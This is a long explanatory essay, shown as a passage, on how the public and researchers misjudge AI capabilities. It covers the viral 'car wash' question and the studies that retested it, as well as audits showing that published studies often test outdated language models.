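*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers, so they knew its exact accuracy on each task. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate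 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory.

A person who knows nothing else about a new task can reasonably draw some conclusions from an AI's performance on other tasks. It is more worrying that people both relied on evidence from unrelated tasks and made too little use of the evidence in front of them. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't.

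People can also extend a belief about one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms, a "one bad apple" effect. Someone who stops trusting "AI" after one chatbot gives a bad answer is generalizing in the same way, from one system to the whole class.

Neither using a product nor having professional training necessarily corrects a mistaken expectation about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants used a chatbot on tasks that included recreating a target image, and their ratings reflected what they had expected more than how the system performed. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which radiologists with access to high-quality AI predictions became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. *This human study did not involve human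 subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models to simulate people not to assume that, because a model's responses resemble human ones, its performance will carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

### Different people see different systems

Even people who reasoned perfectly would disagree if they had seen different models. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy argued that this was happening between two groups, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and judged AI by its silly mistakes. The other used the newest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, inside harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both groups accurately reported what they saw, but they talked past each other.

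Karpathy also argued that paying for the best model wouldn't be enough to close the gap, because recent gains were concentrated in technical fields. He gave two reasons. First, developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can by running a program's tests. There is no such check for a good essay or sound advice. Second, technical work is worth more to business customers, so companies put more effort into it. A person who asks the newest model for help with a birthday speech may therefore notice little change.

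The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode was running on a much older and weaker model, from the era of GPT-4o, although people naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, voice mode answered April 2024, two years earlier. That is consistent with an older model, though a model's statement about itself is not proof. Viral clips of voice mode failing at simple questions were therefore evidence about an old model under a current product name.

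OpenAI has since replaced that voice mode. Bonifacic (2026) reported on the new version in July, in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. The older modes stayed in the settings, so a clip from this autumn could show either system. OpenAI will not remove the older modes until 11 December, according to Sunny K S in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*

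### Which systems do most people use?

Karpathy was generalising from what he saw online, but survey data support his point about exposure. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI. About half had used no AI service in the past week. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 31%, followed by Google's Gemini at 21%. Claude was at 3%. Only 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school.

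Among those who had used AI in the past week:

- 80% had at some point used it to look something up or get a recommendation, and 37% for technical work such as mathematics, data analysis or programming.
- 15% had ever had a voice conversation with an AI, and 9% had ever used an agent that completes tasks on its own.
- 62% said that even on their busiest day that week they had used it for only one or two quick tasks.

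Many people who have laughed at a voice-mode video have probably never used voice mode. Users also may not know which model they are getting. In one survey question, 25% of those asked weren't sure how often a service had switched them to a slower or less capable version. Nearly half of Gemini's users had come across it as a summary at the top of Google's search results, which is very different from using a coding agent.

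Payment records are consistent with this. New England Public Media (2026) reported that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February, based on Bank of America's customer data. According to CBS News, the vast majority of paying households spend $20 a month, and far fewer choose the more expensive "pro" plans. Household figures leave out employers' subscriptions, but the people in Karpathy's second group are clearly a small minority.

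There is much less evidence on how accurately the public judges what AI can do now. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said slower. This suggests many people had underestimated the pace, but someone can be surprised by progress and still overrate what AI can do. Measuring accuracy means asking people to predict a particular model's score and comparing their predictions with the actual score, as Dreyfuss and Raux did. Overtrust is also common. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

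### Do heavy users overrate AI?

Heavy users also generalise from examples, and theirs come from the fields where AI is strongest, so Karpathy's argument doesn't show that they are right and everyone else is behind. A programmer who watches an agent reorganise a whole code base in an hour has seen it succeed at something very hard for people, which is the kind of evidence that raised expectations most in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. If Karpathy is right that progress is concentrated in work a computer can check, that success is a poor guide to how well the same model would advise on a divorce.

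Heavy users are also a selected group. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that 38% of employed people on free tiers used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. Epoch can't tell whether better tools lead people to use AI more at work or demanding work leads them to get better tools. Either way, people who find that AI does their job badly are less likely to keep paying for it, so their experience is under-represented among subscribers. Staff at AI companies are an extreme case. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

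People who use AI heavily for programming have seen hundreds of trials with a current model in a good harness, including failures, so their judgement about programming should count for more than that of someone who tried a free chatbot last year. They are also right that a narrow ability can matter a great deal. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous even if it writes bad speeches. But their experience is much weaker evidence about AI as a whole. A doctor or teacher who has carefully tested a current model on their own work may have a lower opinion of it and be just as well informed.

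## What happens when a viral failure is tested properly?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

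IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics saw the failures as proof that AI isn't intelligent, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test". Defenders blamed the question, which one of them called "stupid and unclear". Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, pointed instead to the models, saying those that failed were typically small or had their reasoning mode switched off. Over the next five months, several people ran tests that bear on all three views.

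### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper published the first large test four days after the post. The company gives developers access to many AI models through one service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich explains that Opper put the question to 53 models with default settings and no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

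When Opper asked the question once, 11 models answered correctly. When it asked ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. The single run was misleading in both directions, since Perplexity's Sonar passed it but failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed it but passed six of the repeats.

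Hay's explanation fits only some of these results. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had a perfect score, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Opper's figures show that 46 of the 53 models did worse than that, although its post says 48. The question was therefore clear enough for most people, but more than a quarter of respondents got it wrong. Presumably nearly all of those respondents know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but answered too quickly to think of it. A model's wrong answer could have a similar explanation.

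Wunderlich nevertheless writes that for the 33 models that never succeeded, the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Ten failures per model can't establish that, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. Opper also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for supplying models with examples and background information, and the post ends by recommending that approach. The post's conclusions therefore need more caution than its counts, since Opper published the data from every run.

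### How a prompt fixed the answer, and how another spoiled it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33. Jo, an independent researcher who builds an interview-coaching product called InterviewMate, asked it the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the distance changed to 100 metres. With no system prompt, it was wrong all 20 times. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Jo then added STAR, a technique for answering job-interview questions, which made the model set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result before giving its recommendation. With STAR, it was right 17 times out of 20.

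Sonnet 4.5 could reach the correct answer without more information. When Jo left out STAR and instead told the model about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it was right only six times. Jo thinks the "Task" step made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had described the task as getting the person there.

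Combining STAR with the user's details gave 19 correct answers out of 20, and adding background about a recent road trip gave 20. Jo credits that background with a gain of five percentage points, but this is only one answer.

Two weeks later, Jo took back part of the first study in a second one, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), which tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in 100 out of 100 trials with the original ten-line STAR prompt. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside InterviewMate's real system prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

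The long prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which Jo believes pushed the model to answer before reasoning. In one informal trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo therefore withdrew the suggestion that the first study had validated InterviewMate's design.

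Length may not have been the cause, though. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which doesn't fit a question about a car wash, and Jo tested no prompts of intermediate length. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so STAR may have contributed little to the perfect score. The studies do show that the wording around a question can move a model from always wrong to nearly always right, and that a fix that works in a short test prompt may fail inside a product.

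### What happened in the chat apps

Most people met the question in a chat app, where the settings are different again. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 51 runs through consumer apps in May 2026, of which 21 failed. Four OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, were wrong with reasoning switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 were right with it on. The four wrong answers with reasoning off were identical, word for word, so someone who had posted them as failures of four different models would have had something closer to one piece of evidence.

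The apps' automatic settings sometimes gave a model too little time to reason. Grok 4.3 was wrong on its "Auto" setting, where it reasoned for two seconds, and right on its other two settings, where it reasoned for longer. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong on every setting, including extended thinking.

Horrocks ran each configuration only once or a few times, so the finer comparisons are weak. For example, DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. Horrocks attributes this to an update, but a model that gets the question right half the time could produce the same result by chance.

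Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, had told IBM that the challenge would no longer work because models had learned it from Reddit, but many still failed it in these May runs. She could be right about the models that passed, which may have seen the question and its answer during training.

### Why a right answer can mislead

Even a model that has never seen the question can give the right answer for a bad reason. In the run that Sonar got right, its stated reason was that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. A model that tends to recommend driving would also pass, without taking into account where the car is.

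Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *The Model Says Walk* by using *paired tests*. Each pair contains two versions of a question that differ in one fact, which should reverse the answer. For example, if the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car and can walk. A model that answered "drive" to the first question because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", while a model that simply defaults to driving will answer "drive" both times.

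They measure this with a score called *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Here *p*A is how often the model picks the cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and *p*R is how often it picks the same option when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always picks driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always picks walking scores 0 − 0 = 0.

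An ordinary test reports only *p*A. The fairer figure is the average accuracy over both versions:

½ [*p*A + (1 − *p*R)] = (1 + *S*)/2

Subtracting this from *p*A gives the amount by which the ordinary test overstates the model's performance:

½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)]

The term *p*R is the rate at which the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − *p*A is the rate at which it misses a requirement that is there. The ordinary test therefore overstates the ability of any model that makes the first mistake more often than the second.

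To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired everyday scenarios. In one of them, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can take home on foot. Five people judged each version of each scenario. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in both versions, and if two further checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times. Six rows show the range:

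| | *p*A (requirement applies) | *p*R (requirement removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The ordinary test would have overstated how well all ten models did. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Opper's test, never missed a requirement here either. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious option in both versions, and paired scoring moved it from first place to fourth. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters, and the margin was small. The raters' score is probably a little too high, because their answers also decided which scenarios stayed in the set.

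Selectivity gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is more appropriate for studying reasoning than for judging how mistakes affect users. Walking to the car wash wastes the trip, whereas a user who drives unnecessarily to collect a lamp still gets it home.

Models missed the requirement most often in the 16 scenarios that resembled the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. When the requirement applied, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92% or more in every other type. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is therefore too broad.

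Paired tests also cast doubt on supposed fixes. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that told the model to break the goal into steps, much as STAR does. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. In an earlier, less controlled set of questions, a prompt seemed to improve Llama 4 Scout's overall score by 6.6 percentage points, but the model became worse at noticing requirements and better only at questions that had none. Jo never asked a version of the question where walking was correct, so the STAR results can't show whether the prompt made the model reason about the car or just made it more likely to say "drive".

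Even the grading can go wrong. Researchers often use a second model to mark answers, and Li and colleagues tested the effect of mentioning the hidden requirement in that model's instructions. On questions where the requirement no longer applied, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when its instructions mentioned the requirement, and made no errors when they didn't.

### How one model got opposite results

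GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, answered "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs. But Li and colleagues found that it rated "drive" as more likely than "walk" on all six wordings of the car wash question they tried, by a factor of about 11 on average. Luck can't explain the difference, because a model that answered with those odds would have less than one chance in 100 million of answering "drive" at most once in ten runs.

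The two tests measured different things. Opper let the model write a response and recorded its choice. In this part of their study, Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" straight after the question and read off the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. This shows which answer the model favors before it writes any reasoning. Opper's method shows the answer the model gives after writing, and what it writes can lead it to the wrong answer, for instance a remark about how short the distance is.

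The difference in distance, 50 metres for Opper and 100 metres here, is an unlikely cause, because the model still leaned towards "drive" at ten metres. When the model did write answers, on CORE-100's car-wash-type scenarios, it chose correctly only 48% of the time, which also suggests that the method explains the difference. But those scenarios aren't the original question, and the studies used different wording and software. Settling the matter would require using both methods on exactly the same prompt.

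The preference for "drive" was also less impressive than it looked. Li and colleagues varied the distance from ten metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood the requirement would favour driving to the car wash equally at every distance. But in all seven models they tested this way, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same pattern for both trips. Needing the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving.

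For six of the models, that shift was too small to outweigh their strong preference for walking short distances. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away, so a shift of ordinary size was enough to produce the right answer.

### Newer models and harder questions

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 new questions, each of which rests on something impossible. One kind involves refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station and includes figures that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 55% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for MiniMax-M2.7.

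These percentages are a poor guide to everyday performance, because the researchers tried candidate questions on a strong model, rewrote the ones it answered correctly, and kept those that made it fail. Every question also contains a trap, so a prompt that makes a model object more often will raise its score even if the model also starts objecting to sensible requests. Wu and colleagues report that such prompts worked well, but their results, like Jo's, don't show whether this happened.

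Wu and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had noticed the problem and carried on anyway. When they asked four of the models about the underlying fact on its own, each answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that models have the relevant common sense and fail to apply it. That is convincing for these cases, but because the models had already mentioned the problem, the result doesn't show what the models knew when they missed it completely.

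The evidence that models have the knowledge is better for the car wash itself. When Jo asked Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, although that question gives a heavy hint. In CORE-100, all ten models were right at least 95% of the time once a clause stated the requirement. The defenders were therefore right that the missing information mattered, but most people fill it in without being told, which most models failed to do in February 2026.

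The original screenshots were evidence of a real weakness in many models, which gave practical advice without checking that it would achieve the user's goal. They didn't show that language models in general can't reason about such things, since some models passed every time and others passed with a different prompt or setting. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the results don't show how later ones such as GPT-6 Astra would do. Fresh paired questions would be a better test of those later models than the original question, which would reveal little by now.

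### Checking that the failure happened

Anyone could check Kévin's post by asking the same chatbots the same question, and many people did. Other viral failures have been partly or wholly invented. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to users across the United States. Screenshots of absurd answers spread within days. Some were genuine, including one that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

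Other screenshots were fake, according to Liz Reid, the head of Google Search. In a blog post on 30 May, she said the fakes included dangerous advice about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and wrote that "those AI Overviews never appeared." Google had an interest in saying so, but such images are easy to forge, because an ordinary web browser lets anyone edit the text of a page before taking a screenshot.

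Reid encouraged people to run the searches themselves, which is a sensible first step but can't always settle the question. If an answer doesn't reappear, the screenshot may be forged, but the company may also have removed the answer, or the system may have produced something different the second time. A link to the original conversation or a complete log is much better evidence, because a reader can't be sure from a screenshot alone that the exchange happened even once.

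## Why do so many published studies describe models that have been surpassed?

Unlike a screenshot, a published study normally provides details such as its method, its sample and the names of the models. But by the time it comes out, few readers may still have those models in mind when they think of AI. Early in 2026, researchers at Oxford University reported that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

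*Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor published in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how often published studies describe models that have been surpassed. They conclude that the best model in a typical study was almost a generation behind the frontier at the time of testing, and that the gap is growing. The evidence that a gap exists is strong, but the estimate of its size depends on some shaky assumptions.

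### How the audit measured the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". After they removed duplicates, non-English papers and informal reports, 112,303 records remained. They then used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 studies. Medicine was the largest of the five named fields, ahead of law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

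To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index borrows a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each study,

gap = ECI of the best publicly available model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the study

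Counting only the best model in each study favors the researchers, who may have drawn most of their conclusions from a weaker one. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

Among the 12,668 studies with a calculable gap, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half ranged from about 1 to 17. In 17% of studies the gap was zero because the researchers had tested the best model available. The median gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63.

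To convert points into generations, they averaged the gains from four upgrades, including the one from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and got about 12 points per generation. The median study was 10.45 points behind, or about 85% of a generation. Epoch AI says that 8 points is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

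The gap also grew by an average of 4.07 points, or a third of a generation, with each year of publication. The growth was uneven, so this average is a poor basis for predicting next year's gap. The median gap was 12.63 points in 2023, when the typical paper behind the frontier tested GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. It fell to 2.21 in 2024, probably because GPT-4 had become the most common choice and was still close to the frontier, then rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards. Better models had arrived by then, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 were still the two most common choices in early 2026.

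### Age, tier and missing settings

A study can be out of date because its model is old or because the model was never the strongest in its developer's range. To measure the second problem, Gringras and Salahshoor looked at 4,014 studies where the developer had released a stronger model within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, so testing a lower-tier model could put a study as far behind as a delay of one model generation.

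The third component is configuration, which they couldn't convert into points. Instead, they counted how often researchers reported it in the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable full text:

- 18.4% gave the date of the test.
- 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. Only 2.2% of abstracts on such models did.
- 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had any.
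- 1.2% reported every setting that applied.

When a study doesn't report a setting, readers can't tell whether it was suitable, and the setting can determine the result, as reasoning mode did for Grok 4.1 in Opper's car wash test.

Reporting is better in leading journals, though not on every detail. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 papers from top medical journals. Nearly all (96.9%) gave the model's version, but only about half gave the test date or the exact prompt, and only 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Even a stated version can be vague. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 recent papers and reports and found that only seven identified an exact model snapshot or something equally precise.

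Readers often can't fill in these details later. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) set out to replicate a study of how well GPT models find security flaws in blockchain programs. It notes that OpenAI had scheduled all three model snapshots used in the original study for shutdown in 2026. A model's behaviour can also change while its identifier stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found such a change but could not establish its cause.

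### From one model to "AI"

About 52.5% of the abstracts in *Frontier Lag* made class-level claims about "AI" or language models in general. That figure includes a correction for the AI coder's mistakes. DeepSeek gave this label to about 42% of abstracts. When Gringras and Salahshoor compared its labels with human ones on 231 papers, it had caught roughly 76% of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. A simplified version of their correction is

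true share ≈ (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.76 − 0.05) ≈ 0.52

The two human coders sometimes disagreed. One coder's labels alone give 50.2% and the other's give 58.6%, so "about half" is a safe summary. The odds that an abstract made such a claim also rose by about 23% a year.

These claims are risky because models differ in more than overall strength. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that findings about GPT-4 don't automatically apply to Llama or Claude, since differences in design and training can make them behave differently on identical tasks. The audit counts class-level claims the same way whether they come from a study of a dozen leading models or a study of GPT-4o mini, although the larger study can better support claims about "language models".

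Relatively few studies had all the problems. Among 8,921 papers in fields where a comparison with people would normally be expected, 8.9% tested models at least 12 points behind the frontier, had a weak or unreported setup, and drew a conclusion about models as a class without a human comparison.

### How solid is the 10-point gap?

The median gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. For the 746 studies that stated a usable date and had a model with an ECI score, it was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who record dates are also more careful to choose a current model, or because 180 days is too short a delay to assume for the other studies. If testing typically took place a year before publication, the overall median falls to 3.83, close to the figure for studies with known dates.

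That would mean many researchers picked a fairly current model, but it wouldn't help their readers. Using the publication date wherever the test date is unknown raises the median to 14.84 points, which is roughly how far behind a typical study is when it comes out. The 10.45 figure may therefore exaggerate how outdated the researchers' choices were and understate how outdated their results are for readers.

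Many papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor count this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in recent papers. By their count, 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of these name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Assuming instead that "ChatGPT" meant the best model available in the app at the time lowers the overall median to 2.21. That is too generous, because the models named in the full text of later papers were usually older than GPT-4o. Choosing a likely model by date gives a median of 9.01, and leaving out the papers that say only "ChatGPT" gives 7.49.

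The tier result is weaker. Of the 4,014 studies, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The dates in the audit's database put those two models 90 days apart, just inside the limit, but OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days. With that date, the median difference drops from 12.63 to 8.54. On another capability scale, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero. The comparison also includes only studies for which a stronger model existed, so the difference couldn't have been negative on the ECI scale.

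Finally, an AI model did nearly all the coding of the papers, and the checks against human judgement only partly followed the plan. The two human coders often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one, and their agreement score was 0.68. Their protocol required 0.80 and said to fix any shortfall before continuing, but they continued anyway and later switched to a fixed rule of taking the strongest model listed. The new rule probably didn't inflate the gap, because the other definitions they tried gave medians between 10.45 and 14.01.

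The median gap stayed positive on all three capability scales and under every tested assumption about dates, so it is safe to say that the typical study tests a model behind the frontier. It is much less certain whether that model was a few points or a full generation behind when it was tested.

### Do sceptics test weaker models?

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions about AI were further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, although they had registered that prediction before doing the analysis. The prediction reflected a common argument from defenders of AI, who often dismiss a negative finding because the model was old. Negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. They were 0.90 points further behind in journals alone, but 1.72 points closer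 among preprints (papers posted without peer review). All of these differences are small next to the overall gap.

Lag therefore isn't mainly a problem with sceptical papers, and enthusiastic papers have weaknesses too. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) used GPT-4o to label over 2,000 papers. It found that claims that models can reason became more common between 2023 and 2024 among papers claiming record results. Papers claiming that models can reason often used other language models to judge the answers, whereas papers claiming that they can't used people.

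But the same lag can be a bigger problem for findings that AI can't do something. The next release may overturn them, whereas positive findings tend to stay true because new models can usually do what their predecessors did.

Testing a model that has since been surpassed doesn't necessarily make a study's finding false. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that it does, and they didn't rerun any of the studies on newer models. An older finding can still hold. In the car wash tests, for example, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off gave the same wrong answer as GPT-5.2, so a paper on GPT-5.2 would have been three versions out of date but still right about GPT-5.5 in that setting.

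### Why researchers end up with older models

Peer review is the most obvious cause. In Iacono's 40 papers and reports, the newest model tested in a journal article was a median of 395 days old at publication, compared with 56 days for a preprint. Iacono chose the papers by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so these numbers don't describe the whole field. Fast publication didn't guarantee a recent model. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the paper's newest model was already about 287 days old. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

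Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, looked at 11,628 medical papers. Among those that named a model with a known release date, the average time from the newest model's release to publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, since discontinued models keep getting older. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have risen to almost 33 months. Moving to newer models offset a little over half of that increase.

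Randomised trials, the most rigorous medical studies, were among the furthest behind. In the median trial, the newest model tested was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the length of the research. They found that 62% of trials had tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies.

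But their method can't clearly separate the two explanations. They assume that each study used the newest version of its model family available at publication. A trial that tested the first GPT-4 and took two years to appear would therefore count as having used a much later version, which would hide the delay. A slow trial that used GPT-3.5 when it was new would count as a study of a discontinued model. They also treat "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family, and half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version in the title or abstract, so some of the 62% may reflect vague naming. Only 22 trials named a family still in development. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that the length of a trial may also play a part.

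Cost and access are plausible causes, but none of these studies measured their effects. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that research grants often include no money for access to commercial models, which may push academics towards free ones. Testing the best models can be expensive, as Epoch AI's run of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős was. Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the model they had planned to use for coding papers with DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per unit of text.

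Habit probably matters as well. GPT-4 was the most commonly studied model in every quarter from early 2024 to the autumn of 2025, long after stronger ones were available. Keeping the same model makes a new study easier to compare with earlier ones, and researchers may reuse a setup that already works. These are reasonable motives, but a paper needs to state them so readers understand why the model is old.

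### When an older or cheaper model is the right choice

A weaker model is sometimes the right one to test because it is the one people use. A hospital deciding whether patients can rely on a free chatbot needs a test of that chatbot, and the Ipsos survey suggests that few people pay for anything better. Businesses don't always use the top tier either. According to the investor Tunguz, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the text that Anthropic's models processed a month after its launch, and OpenAI's most expensive mainline model accounted for about a quarter of the text that OpenAI's models processed. These are rough figures from a blog post, but they suggest that testing only the strongest models would miss most of what people use.

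Researchers also have a scientific reason to accept a less capable model, which is that others can repeat the test. They can download an open-weight model and keep an exact copy for years, but they can't rerun a test on a commercial snapshot once the company retires it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. A researcher who chose the strongest open model so that others could repeat the work would therefore start with a gap not much smaller than the median that *Frontier Lag* reports.

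Gringras and Salahshoor planned to test how much this defence explains by repeating their analysis with a lower frontier that excluded the most expensive models, but they didn't have the historical prices. So it is unclear how much of the gap would disappear if one compared studies with the models that people could readily afford.

Testing a surpassed model is easiest to defend when the model is cheap and still in use. Testing GPT-3.5 in 2026 isn't justified unless some product still runs on it or the researchers want to study its history. Even when the test is justified, the results support a conclusion only about the product tested. A regulator may need to know that the free version of ChatGPT gave unsafe advice in March 2026, but the broader claim that AI gives unsafe advice needs evidence from stronger models too.

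Late evidence can still be valuable when there is no other independent evidence. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said that companies spend their time producing models that address problems people have observed. A study may therefore go out of date partly because a company fixed the problems it found.

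### Which conclusions age slowly

The "half-lives" in Iacono's title are only a metaphor. A real half-life would mean that half of all findings went out of date in some fixed period, and half of the remainder in the next. Iacono estimates no such rate and instead argues that different claims age at different speeds, even within the same paper. The table follows Iacono's categories, with examples from research described earlier:

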